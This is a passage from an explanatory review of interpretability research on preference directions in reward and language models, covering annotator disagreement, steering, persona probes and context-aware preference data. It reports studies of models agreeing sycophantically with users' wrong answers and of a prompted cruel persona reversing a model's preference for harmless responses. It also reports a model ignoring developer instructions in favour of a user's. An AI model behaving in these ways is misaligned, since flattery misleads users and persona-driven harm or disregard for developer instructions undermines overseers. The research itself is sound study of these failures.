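The choice of units can also change which axis looks most contested. Suppose annotators' weights have a variance of 4 on directness and 1 on length, so directness looks more contested. If we multiply all directness scores by 3 and divide the weights by 3, the rewards stay the same. For example, a score of 2 with a weight of 3 becomes a score of 6 with a weight of 1, and both give 6 points of reward. But the variance of the directness weights falls by a factor of 9, to 4/9, so length now looks more contested.

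Working with Vw removes the arbitrary units of V, but the activations also have units. Researchers often divide each number in an activation vector by its standard deviation before fitting. This changes the deviations and can change their principal axes. It can also change the fit, because rescaling changes which directions a penalty on large deviations discourages.

One solution is to rank axes by the variance they cause in reward. If the axes are uncorrelated across the texts, the variance from each axis is the variance of its weights multiplied by the variance of the texts along it.

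| Axis | Variance of weights | Variance of texts | Variance in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directness | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Directness, stretched threefold | 4/9 | 9 | 4 |
| Length | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Length, in texts that vary three times as much in length | 1 | 9 | 9 |

Stretching an axis no longer affects the ranking, but the choice of texts still does. Directness ranks first in one dataset and length ranks first in another whose responses vary more in length, even though the annotators' preferences are the same. This is a problem for claims about what divides people in general, though not for claims about what divides annotators in a particular dataset. If direct answers also tend to be short, the product can't separate the contributions of directness and length.

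The overall amount of disagreement has no natural unit either. Some reward models give each response a mean and a standard deviation. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. A standard deviation of 2 in one model therefore doesn't indicate more disagreement than a standard deviation of 1 in another. The paper adds information about whether each response exceeds two fixed thresholds, which is enough to determine both the means and the standard deviations.

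### Do neurons provide natural axes?

A network's neurons, the units inside each layer, are an obvious candidate for preferred axes because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Rotating the neurons would therefore change what the network computes. But most of the activations discussed so far are running totals that the layers add to, and no such function gives those totals preferred axes. A direction in them may also involve many neurons.

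Using neurons as coordinates would still require choosing units and deciding what each neuron stands for. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) show how much can depend on these choices in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*. They gave the model 54 moral prompts and used Transluce, an interpretability platform, to list the neurons that responded most strongly. Transluce sets the units by dividing each activation by an extreme value for that neuron, and it labels each neuron with an AI-written description.

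The researchers labeled a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained certain words. In 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one other person, these neurons were about four times as common among the top ten as in the full list. But one neuron, described as responding to ethical dilemmas and utilitarianism, was in the top ten for all 31 prompts. Relabeling it as "not ethics-related" reduced the ratio to about two.

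### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Even with fixed axes, a direction can change its meaning as a conversation goes on. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly using Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They asked yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, supplied both possible answers, and took the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They then used logistic regression to find a "factuality" direction. For each question, they subtracted the false answer's score on this direction from the true answer's. If the total of these differences is positive, the direction still separates true from false; if it is negative, the direction has reversed.

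The original direction for identifying true answers reversed after the user told the model that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included two examples of wrong answers. It may have tracked only which answer was expected. The researchers therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, so that the new direction had to identify true answers whether or not the model was supposed to give them.

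The new direction also reversed, but only for some questions. The researchers replayed a published conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and another in which a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The direction kept working for basic science questions, but on questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", false answers now scored as more factual than true ones. The model's own answers changed in a similar way, with accuracy falling only from 99% to 95% on general questions but from 78% to zero on questions about chakras.

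The role the model plays seems to matter more than the subject. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. It moved much less after science fiction stories that were clearly fiction. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of the model and almost absent in one with 4 billion. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and asking the test question may have affected the activations.

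They studied factuality and ethics, not annotators' preferences. But if a preference direction reversed in the same way, it could look contested even though nobody disagreed. In a dataset like PRISM, where people wrote their own prompts, Ruth might have asked mostly practical questions while Sam set up role-play. Directness might point one way in the activations for practical questions and the opposite way for role-play. Ruth and Sam would then get opposite weights even if they both liked direct answers. Reversals could also hide a real preference, because the weights of someone who wrote both kinds of prompt would cancel.

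### One direction, several personas

A prompt can also assign the model a character. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects a model's own preferences, rather than those of annotators, in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They repeatedly offered a model a choice of two tasks and used its choices to score 6,000 tasks. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the activations at the end of each task prompt. For Gemma 3, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 on new tasks and at 0.83 on topics absent from the probe's training data.

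The researchers then tested the probe on pairs of responses on the same topic, one carrying out a harmful request and the other a harmless one. With no persona prompt, the harmless responses scored 4.52 points higher on average. When a prompt told the model it was a cruel character named Damien Kross, the harmful ones scored 1.15 points higher. The order did not reverse for a probe on a separate text-embedding model given the same conversations.

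"What the current persona favors" is a better description of this direction than "harmlessness" because it fits both results, not just the first. The reversal appeared only in Gemma 3, and only at the end of the model's response. At the end of the user's request, and in a larger model called Qwen 3.5, the gap shrank without changing sign.

Gilg and colleagues also compared seven personas, including the default assistant, a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character. They trained a probe on each persona and used it to predict the choices of the other six. All 42 combinations did better than assuming the two personas had the same preferences. For example, the default assistant's preferences correlated with the evil character's at −0.15, but the assistant's probe predicted the evil character's preferences with a correlation of 0.24.

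Transfer between personas was far from perfect, and the probes stayed strongly biased toward the persona they were trained on. When neither persona was the default assistant, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of its training persona, but at only 0.43 with those of the target persona. The conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* calls the representation "largely shared across personas". The full paper claims only that some preference information transfers, which fits these figures better.

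Probes didn't transfer between the original Qwen 3.5 and a version trained, rather than prompted, to be sadistic. The correlations were −0.10 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. But a probe from a smaller model, Llama 3.1, transferred to 11 versions that other researchers had trained to have different characters, so changing a model's weights doesn't always prevent transfer. More varied training data also improved transfer. With the total number of tasks fixed, using four personas instead of one raised the average correlation on other personas from 0.49 to 0.71.

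These results show a risk in using personas to study disagreement. In the models of annotators described earlier, the activations for a response are the same for everyone, and only the directions differ. A persona prompt changes the activations themselves. Suppose a researcher prompts a model to imitate Ruth and then Sam, and computes a preference direction for each. The two directions could be identical even though the personas choose opposite answers, because the direct answer scores high on that direction under Ruth's prompt and low under Sam's. The researcher would have to compare the scores to see the disagreement.

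### The words in the prompt

A feature may also be prominent only because of the prompt's wording. In the audit by Dasdan and colleagues, 15 of the trolley prompts changed how someone could save the five people, for example with a lever, a software command or a bribe. Another 16 kept the lever but changed who was on the tracks. The top neurons often matched the setting. One described as "Override" ranked high for the software command, and one described as "junction" did for prompts about a laser sensor and a siren.

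One neuron, whose description mentions pulling a lever, was among the five strongest neurons without an ethics label in 7 of the 16 prompts that varied the people, but in only 1 of the 15 that varied the mechanism. A neuron that responds to the word "lever" would produce the same pattern, because all 16 prompts in the first group contain the word and most in the second don't. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the model was responding to the mechanism when it should have been responding to the people. The researchers acknowledge that the word could explain the result, and also that they chose the neuron after looking at the results, which weakens their significance test (p = 0.037).

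Under a hypothesis called frame-conditioned moral computation, the prompt's vocabulary selects a family of features, and the model then produces its answer within that frame. Other explanations are possible. Neurons may simply respond to the prompt's words without affecting the answer. Medical features may be a proper part of reasoning about a medical dilemma. The model may mainly be comparing five deaths with one, or it may have learned to be cautious when asked to choose between named groups.

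The audit can't distinguish these explanations. The researchers kept one response per prompt, took the neuron data and the model's verdicts from different responses, and could not tell activity during the prompt from activity during the answer. A better test would be to reword each dilemma without changing anything morally relevant, and measure the neurons before the model begins to answer.

The same confound can affect preference data. If everyone who asks about medicine prefers caution, a "caution" direction might partly detect medical words. Rewording the prompts would help show whether it does.

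### Five ethical frameworks

Concept directions can also fail when the data change. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) asked whether models represent ethics as a single scale from bad to good. They used a benchmark with separate sets of scenarios about duties (deontology), consequences (utilitarianism), character (virtue), fairness (justice) and everyday moral intuitions (commonsense). In six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, they trained a linear probe on each set and tested it on the others.

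In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, probes trained and tested on the same framework reached 95% accuracy on virtue and 84% on utilitarianism. They did much worse when tested on a different framework. A deontology probe was right 67% of the time on virtue, and a commonsense probe was right 51% of the time on justice, where guessing would give 50%. The probes often assigned high confidence to their wrong answers.

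Xu and colleagues conclude that the models don't use a single good/bad dimension, because such a dimension would transfer equally well everywhere. But further tests they ran after submitting the paper weakened their case. When they reworded scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the old and new wordings correlated only weakly, because the probes had partly learned the benchmark's phrasing. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions changed whether the models picked option A or B, but did not make their ethical judgments more accurate.

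The researchers consider the uneven transfer robust as a description, but it is poor evidence about how models represent ethics. Each framework has its own dataset with its own style, so a probe that relies on phrasing would transfer well between datasets with similar wording and badly between others. A model with a single moral dimension could also produce that pattern. Writing the same scenarios in every dataset's style would help separate ethical content from wording.

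Another result from Xu and colleagues resembles a search for contested concepts. The model's choices varied more across attempts when the deontology and utilitarianism probes confidently disagreed about a scenario, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36 in three models. This might reflect a conflict between two moral views. But the study did not control for difficulty, so the scenarios might just be hard to understand, which could cause both the disagreement between the probes and the variation in the model's choices.

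### Would a new sample give the same direction?

A split-half test measures how much a direction depends on the sample. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, applied one to sentiment. For each language they had 100 pairs of messages, one pleased and one annoyed, spread over 25 topics. They used ten topics to choose a layer of the model and the other fifteen for the test:

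1. Divide the fifteen topics at random into groups of seven and eight, keeping all the pairs about a topic together.
2. Compute a difference-in-means direction from each group.
3. Take the cosine between the two directions.
4. Repeat with 100 random divisions and average the results.

Each topic stays in one half because shared subject matter would make the directions look more alike. The table shows the range across four models for text by native writers.

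| Language | Split-half agreement |
|---|---|
| English | 0.74 to 0.87 |
| Hausa | 0.59 to 0.76 |
| Yoruba | 0.10 to 0.40 |

A probe can be accurate even when the direction doesn't reproduce. In one model, agreement for Yoruba was only 0.10, but a probe at the same layer still classified the sentiment of new messages correctly 62.5% of the time. Different samples may contain different clues to sentiment, each good enough for classification. Said and colleagues also found that difference-in-means directions agreed better than the weights of logistic regression probes in all 23 comparisons.

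The two halves can agree closely on a direction that reflects sentence length rather than the intended concept. In one case, they agreed at 0.94, and the direction had a cosine of 0.997 with one for sentence length. Length is easy to measure and reproduces very well, so Said and colleagues rejected any layer where the overlap with length reached 0.15. Agreement was lower in Yoruba, but three languages are too few to explain why.

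#### The same scores from different vectors

Eldagla and colleagues ran a similar test on annotators, dividing 941 people from Community Alignment into two separate groups and fitting a consensus direction to each. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.37. But their scores on held-out pairs correlated at 0.92, and the first group's direction predicted the second group's choices almost as well as the second group's own direction did (67.0% against 67.2%).

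A low cosine between two groups' directions doesn't prove that the groups have different tastes. Texts don't vary equally along every direction, so two directions with a low cosine can still rank responses similarly. For example, (1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, −2) have a cosine of −0.6, but they rank responses in the same order if every response has the same third coordinate. The probes that Gilg and colleagues trained on different personas had an average cosine of only 0.09, yet they could partly predict each other's personas.

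When the texts change as well, even the scores may change. The consensus directions from PRISM and Community Alignment had a cosine similarity of 0.03, and their scores on Community Alignment pairs had a correlation of 0.61. The PRISM direction was correct on 59.8% of those pairs, compared with 63.6% for the pretrained reward model.

A personal direction can be stable without reflecting a person's own taste. When Eldagla and colleagues refitted their model on different training and test splits, each person's direction had an average cosine of 0.86 with its earlier version. But the consensus direction was equally stable, and the personal directions were nearly identical to it. To show that a person has a reproducible taste of their own, a researcher would have to subtract the consensus direction from that person's direction in each fit and compare what remains.

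#### Who wrote the examples?

The concept directions researchers use to name their findings have the same weakness. Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models the same instructions for writing pairs of texts that differed in one concept. Directions from two halves of the same model's texts were similar, with cosines between 0.85 and 0.99, but directions from different models' texts agreed less.

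| Concept | Cosine between the two models' directions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Repetition | −0.25 |

The two directions for repetition are partly opposite, although both sets of examples looked correct when the researchers read them. A split-half test would not have revealed this, because the same model wrote both halves. Eldagla and colleagues recommend reporting which model wrote the examples, or averaging over several models.

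### Checks for a contested direction

Before claiming to have found a direction that divides annotators, a researcher should be able to show the following:

1. Annotators' own directions predict their new choices better than the consensus direction does, and better than a randomly chosen stranger's direction.
2. That advantage disappears after shuffling which annotator gave which label. Eldagla and colleagues ran a related control on the consensus direction by reversing labels at random, which reduced its accuracy to about 50%.
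3. The conclusion doesn't depend on arbitrary axes or units. The researcher should identify actual pairs of responses that people split over, and give the units behind any claim that one axis is "most contested".
4. The disagreement reappears among different annotators and, in a separate test, on different prompts. Both tests should compare scores as well as vectors. If two axes have similar variances, they may swap places between samples, so it is better to compare the planes they span.
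5. The direction still works after someone rewords the prompts, matches the responses for length, or has a different model write the examples that give the direction its name.
6. The same people stay on the same sides in opening messages, in long conversations and when the model plays a different role.

The personal directions that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to PRISM and Community Alignment fail the first check, so there is little reason to run the others on them. The preference for prose or lists in Community Alignment is a better candidate for the other checks, because giving it a personal weight slightly improved predictions.

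## Does changing a direction change what a model prefers or says?

A probe that reads directness from a reward model's activations doesn't show whether directness affects the score. Suppose the activations contain one number for clarity and another for directness, and the model's last step multiplies clarity by 2 and directness by 0. The probe could read directness perfectly, but changing the directness number wouldn't change any score.

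Researchers have two main ways to test whether a model uses a direction. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations. Projecting the direction out removes whatever part of the activations lies along it. For activations h and a direction v of length one:

steering: new h = h + αv

projecting out: new h = h − (h · v)v

In the earlier example, the direction from cautious to direct answers was (0.8, −0.6), and a text at (5, 2) projected to 2.8. Steering with α = 2 moves that text to (6.6, 0.8), which projects to 4.8. Projecting the direction out moves the text to (2.76, 3.68), which projects to zero.

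Steering tests whether a direction can influence the model's output, and projecting the direction out tests whether the model was relying on something along it. The results can differ. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), removing a direction that predicted failures on medical questions lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, but steering did not correct the failures. Both tests need a comparison with random directions, since a large enough change along any direction disrupts a model.

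### Removing biases from reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, projected biases out of five reward models. To find a direction for length, they padded correct answers to math problems from about 170 words to about 480 and computed the difference in means between the short and long versions. Each problem also had a wrong answer, and a reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long.

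None of the five models did. The oldest favored long answers, while several newer ones penalized them, probably because their developers had tried to remove the older bias. Projecting out the length direction narrowed the gap in both cases. It also worked on a general benchmark, where the correlation between length and score in the oldest model fell from 0.61 to 0.07.

The reward models also penalized hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Projection reduced this penalty, but it can also remove useful information. In another test, Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured whether the reward models favored higher confidence on the questions they got right. The table shows the correlation before and after removing the directions for stated confidence.

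| Reward model | Unchanged | Half removed | Fully removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Full removal helped the first two models but hurt the two Llama models, which had been the best calibrated.

Sycophancy was harder to remove. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question a reward model could otherwise get right, the five models favored the wrong answer 24 to 63% of the time. Projection could not reduce this without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems. Fein and colleagues also found that reward models favor or penalize the writing styles of particular language models, and they consider this bias too complex for a single direction to capture.

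Average accuracy on the general benchmark fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, with all the corrections combined. The statistical test was lenient because it only ruled out a loss of 5 points or more.

When a reward model's last step is a weighted sum, projecting a direction out of the final activations has the same effect as removing it from that step's weights. These experiments therefore show that the last step used length, but they don't show how earlier layers used it.

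Fein and colleagues could call the length preference a bias because they knew which answers were correct. Ruth and Sam's dispute has no correct answer to check against. Projecting out directness would stop it from affecting the reward model's scores for either of them, as pooled training does when the two sides balance.

### Six concepts in two reward models

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) steered two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Eldagla and colleagues used Skywork's activations. The table gives the cosine between each concept direction and the direction the model uses to compute its score, and then the change in score from adding one unit of the concept.

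| Concept | Skywork: cosine | Skywork: change | ArmoRM: cosine | ArmoRM: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | +1.002 | 0.074 | +0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | +0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | +0.847 | 0.080 | +0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | +0.825 | 0.047 | +0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | +0.766 | 0.062 | +0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | +0.711 | 0.080 | +0.0063 |

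The effects look large in Skywork and almost absent in ArmoRM, partly because the two models score on very different scales. For pairs about helpfulness, the typical gap between the preferred and rejected responses was 6.4 points in Skywork and 0.08 in ArmoRM. One unit of helpfulness moves the score by about 13% of a typical gap in Skywork and 10% in ArmoRM. For agreement, the figures are 16% and 4%, so scale doesn't explain all of the difference between the models.

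The steering results also provide little information beyond the cosines. By default, Nadaf's software adds the direction at the final layer, just before the model computes the score. If that computation is a weighted sum, the change in score must be proportional to the cosine. In Skywork, the ratio of the change in score to the cosine is between 2.8 and 3.0 for all six concepts. Steering at an earlier layer would be a better test, because the later layers could respond to the added direction.

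Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both raise Skywork's score. The examples used to compute the two directions may share some other property that Skywork rewards.

#### Attribution and patching

Nadaf also compared two ways of finding which parts of a reward model matter to its score. Linear attribution relies on the final activations being a sum of contributions from the model's components. It projects each contribution onto the scoring direction to find how many points it adds. Patching is a causal test that replaces a component's output for the preferred response with its output for the rejected one and measures how much the score changes.

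Attribution and patching ranked the 64 components very differently. The average rank correlation was −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For one Skywork pair, the last component had the largest attribution, at 5.6 points, but patching it had almost no effect. The largest patching effect, 30.3 points, came from a component in the first layer.

Nadaf's explanation is that early components affect everything after them, while other parts of the model can compensate for late ones. This can't fully explain the result for the last component, because nothing comes after it to compensate. Nadaf's patching method may be partly responsible. The software copies activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter response. If the rejected response is shorter, the final token of the preferred one stays unchanged, and the model computes its score from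 that token. The comparison also used only three pairs per model. A component's attribution can differ from its causal effect, but these experiments are weak evidence of how often that happens.

### A direction that reduces too much

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested whether a direction for reducing sycophancy also reduces agreement that a developer would want to keep. For each of 25 topics, Buchan told a language model with 8 billion parameters to act as a friend in a casual conversation, stated an opinion, and asked whether the model agreed. In separate trials, Buchan stated the opposite opinion. On seven topics, such as cats or dogs, the model usually agreed with both opinions.

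The steering direction was the average activation when the model disagreed minus the average when it agreed. Adding it reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. It also reduced agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%, from a starting rate of 96%. "Disagreement" is therefore a better name for the direction than "resistance to sycophancy". A test using only false statements would not have shown this, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

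The two kinds of agreement did differ in the model's activations. The directions along which sycophantic agreement varied overlapped much less with those for factual agreement than in random splits of the data. But the steering direction overlapped about equally with both, so that overlap doesn't explain why steering affected one so much more than the other. Buchan suggests that the difference in effect may arise as the model writes its answer, or in individual components whose signals are hidden in the total.

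The side effect also depended on the prompt. At half the steering strength, agreement with correct statements fell by 3% in the casual conversation, but from 100% to 70% when Buchan removed the instruction to act as a friend. These results come from one model. In a second, steering barely reduced sycophancy, so Buchan couldn't test its side effects.

If a direction changes the intended behavior, that is also weak evidence that it represents the concept it is named after. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that directions for general character roles can reduce sycophancy about as well as a direction computed from sycophantic answers.

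### Why the best probe can steer badly

Suppose a model stores two numbers for each response. The first is directness plus length, and the second is length. Subtracting the second from the first gives directness, so (1, −1) is a perfect direction for reading it. If the model's score is the sum of the two numbers, a response that is 1 point more direct scores 1 point higher. But adding (1, −1) to the activations leaves the score unchanged, because the increase in the first number cancels the decrease in the second. Adding (1, 0) instead raises the score by 1.

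Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found a gap of this kind in a real model. They gave language models contradictory instructions, such as a developer's instruction to answer in JSON (a data format) and a user's request for plain prose. One model with 8 billion parameters followed the developer only 10% of the time. Before the model began to answer, a linear probe could predict with 97% accuracy which instruction the model would follow. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts reached 80%.

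They then tried to make the model follow the developer more often, using four of the conflicts.

| Direction added | Developer's instruction followed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| The direction that best separated the two outcomes | 15.6% |
| The average of four probes, one for each conflict | 53.0% |

The average of the four probes reached 39.5% at a strength where each probe alone reached between 11% and 26%. Averaging may have canceled what was specific to each conflict and kept what the conflicts had in common. Even so, two of the eight combinations of conflict and instruction order hardly changed.

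Balp-Straffon and colleagues counted only coherent responses. This mattered because one setting appeared to raise compliance to 27.6%, but 98.3% of its outputs were repetitive loops. In another case, the developer asked for the present tense and the user for the past tense, but the steered model wrote in the future tense. The automatic check accepted this because it only searched for past-tense verbs and found none.

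The best layer for reading a direction can also differ from the best layer for steering with it. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that, in models that process several kinds of media, reading usually works best where the information is most complete, while steering works best earlier, when later layers can still act on the change. The persona-dependent preference vector of Gilg and colleagues shows the same difference in layers, but steering with it still moved the chance that a model would choose a task from about 1% to 99%.

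A direction that separates examples well is still more promising than one that doesn't. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that simple measures of separation strongly predict how well steering works across several model families and datasets. However, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) cites earlier work in which such predictions did not always match the results. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* finds that steering worked best when the differences between paired examples all pointed in a similar direction. Averaging over Ruth's and Sam's opposite choices would therefore cancel the signal a researcher wants.

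### Steering with PRISM preferences

In *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Diaconescu (2026) used 200 pairs of responses from PRISM to compute a difference-in-means direction from rejected to preferred responses, and added it to the activations of a language model with 8 billion parameters. The main test used 100 prompts, 25 in each of four categories. An automated tool scored the toxicity of each new response, and the table shows the average gap between that score and the score of the response the PRISM participant had preferred.

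| Category of prompt | Gap without steering | Gap with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontested factual requests | 0.0052 | 0.0053 |
| Safe, but dependent on context | 0.0145 | 0.0151 |
| Close to a safety boundary | 0.0351 | 0.0237 |
| Safe, but sensitive | 0.0311 | 0.0151 |

The gap shrank only in the last two categories, where Diaconescu expects people's values to differ most. Diaconescu concludes that the direction captures the disputed values, because one that simply reduced toxicity would have had the same effect everywhere. But the gap for factual requests was already close to zero, so reducing toxicity everywhere could produce the same pattern. One of the thesis's examples, about assisted suicide, fits this simpler explanation. The response the participant preferred had a toxicity score of 0.163, and the model's ordinary response scored 0.118. Steering lowered the score to 0.047, further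 from what the participant wanted.

The categories also reflect the subject of the prompt, not measured disagreement. And the direction comes from everyone's pooled choices.

At the strength shown in the table, the overall improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.094). At twice that strength, the improvement was smaller but significant (p = 0.007). Diaconescu reports that the second result remains significant after correction for the 13 settings tested, but given the p-values in the thesis, the standard procedure would require a p-value below about 0.004.

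A second experiment came closer to testing personal differences. Diaconescu computed separate directions for toxicity, identity attacks, profanity and threats, and combined them using weights learned from each participant's choices. Steering then favored the participant's preferred response over the rejected one in 55.3% of 197 cases, compared with 54.3% for the pooled direction. The standard error is about 3.6 points, so neither figure is clearly different from chance or from the other. A simpler set of personal weights, based on the toxicity of responses each participant disliked, reached 59.9%. That is better than chance, but Diaconescu didn't test whether another participant's weights would have worked equally well.

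### Has anyone steered a direction that divides annotators?

Nobody appears to have recovered a direction from annotators' disagreements, steered a model along it, and checked that the annotators responded in opposite ways. Eldagla and colleagues did not steer with their directions or project them out.

Other work on personalization also uses directions but does not test disagreement. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) learns one steering direction from tutoring dialogues and gives each tutor a positive multiplier, so tutors can differ in how far they move along the direction but all move the same way. *FleetPilot* (2026) builds directions from a user's history, and cautions that a contrast between activations may not isolate what the user prefers.

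Steering a reward model wouldn't settle the question. Researchers fit Ruth's and Sam's directions to the model's activations without changing the model, so adding a contested direction to those activations raises Ruth's score and lowers Sam's as a matter of arithmetic. To test whether the direction has a real effect, researchers would need to find the corresponding direction in a language model, steer the model both ways along it as it writes, and show Ruth and Sam the responses without labels. Ruth and Sam should prefer responses steered in opposite directions, and neither should prefer one way over the other when the researchers steer with a random direction of the same size.

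## How should ambiguous preference data be collected and used in training?

When Ruth and Sam choose different answers to the antidepressant question, the right remedy depends on why they differ. If they read the question differently, a developer can add the missing context. If they have different ideas of what "helpful" means, the developer can define it. If they understand both the same way but want different things, more explanation won't make them agree, so the developer has to decide what the model should do.

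### Adding the missing context

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split each judgment into two steps. The first settles the context, such as who is asking and why. The second asks which response is better in that context. They prove a limit on the error of a reward model that works this way:

error in the score gap ≤ error in judging the responses in each context + error in guessing the context

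Suppose 70% of people who ask "Can I stop now?" mean "today, all at once", and for them the cautious answer is 2 points better. The other 30% mean "is a year long enough?", and for them the direct answer is 1 point better. On average, the cautious answer leads by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 points. A model that scores the answers perfectly in each context but treats the two contexts as equally common will estimate the lead at 0.5. The error of 0.6 comes entirely from the wrong estimate of how common each context is.

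To test the second step, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in which context reverses the preference. In one, the prompt is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class should prefer the response that covers nutrition and history, while a student entering a business competition should prefer the one that covers economics. Every pair of responses appears with both contexts, so a model that doesn't use the context will be right half the time.

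| Model | No context | One-sentence criterion | Description of the user's situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with 7 billion parameters | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model, fine-tuned on reversals | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

These examples are easy by design, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the contexts to settle which response was better. Real votes from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, were harder to predict. The fine-tuned model predicted 77.2% of them correctly without context and 78.1% with a context that GPT-4 had guessed from the prompt and responses. Accuracy rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 also saw which response the voter chose, but a context written that way can reveal the choice. Guessing the context afterward seems to add little, so developers would do better to ask annotators for it when they collect the data.

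Even explicit context may have little effect. Pitis and colleagues told models that the user wanted bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. The original 7-billion-parameter model still agreed with the ordinary Chatbot Arena preference 65% of the time, and the fine-tuned version did so 52% of the time.

#### Does context make people agree?

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested this on human judges. They wrote the context as follow-up questions with answers. For example, someone who asks whether coffee is good for them might add that they have hypertension. For each of three pairs of models, three people judged the responses to 100 prompts. The table shows the average share of judges who sided with the majority.

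| Models compared | No context | Judges see context | Judges and models see context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

Agreement rose every time, but only the increase from 66.0% to 74.7% was statistically significant. All these figures are close to chance. Three people who choose at random between two responses all agree a quarter of the time and otherwise split two to one, so their average agreement is 75%. Allowing ties lowers that somewhat.

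Context also made ties more common. When both the judges and the models had context, ties rose from 4% to 20% of majority verdicts for Claude and Llama. If both responses suit the user's situation, people may have little reason to prefer either one.

#### Examples of a person's choices

A developer can also give a reward model a person's earlier choices as context. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether models learn the person's tastes from such examples. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the examples so that they described someone with the opposite tastes. Only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed.

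Including the examples raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97% in one case, so the models were using them in some way. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the person had asked.

Their alternative makes a small change to the model's weights for each person. For each of that person's earlier choices, it adds a term based on the chosen response's activations and subtracts the corresponding term for the rejected one, so swapping the chosen and rejected labels reverses the change. The method improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best competing methods.

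A model can apply a person's preferences too broadly, since a preference that suits one situation may not suit another. *PairPref* (2026) tests for this by pairing a situation in which a model should use a known preference with one in which it should ignore it. A model that always uses the preference scores no better than one that never does when the measure is the difference between the two situations.

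### Writing a more detailed definition

Annotators who disagree about what a label means may need better instructions. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) presents long definitions, called constitutions, for three categories of harmful conversation. The harassment constitution has over 300 lines of rules, exceptions and worked examples.

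To develop the definitions, researchers gave them to language models from different companies. When the models disagreed about a conversation, an AI system found the unclear passage in the definition and drafted a change, which a person could accept or reject.

Berlin and Swanda then gave the finished definitions to human annotators and language models. The table shows how often three people, or three models, did not all agree on whether someone in a conversation was trying to cause or obtain harm.

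| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

There were 392 conversations, so the difference for harassment is about two conversations. The difference for non-violent crime is much larger. People often filed a conversation under a related category, such as financial harm, instead of judging each category separately.

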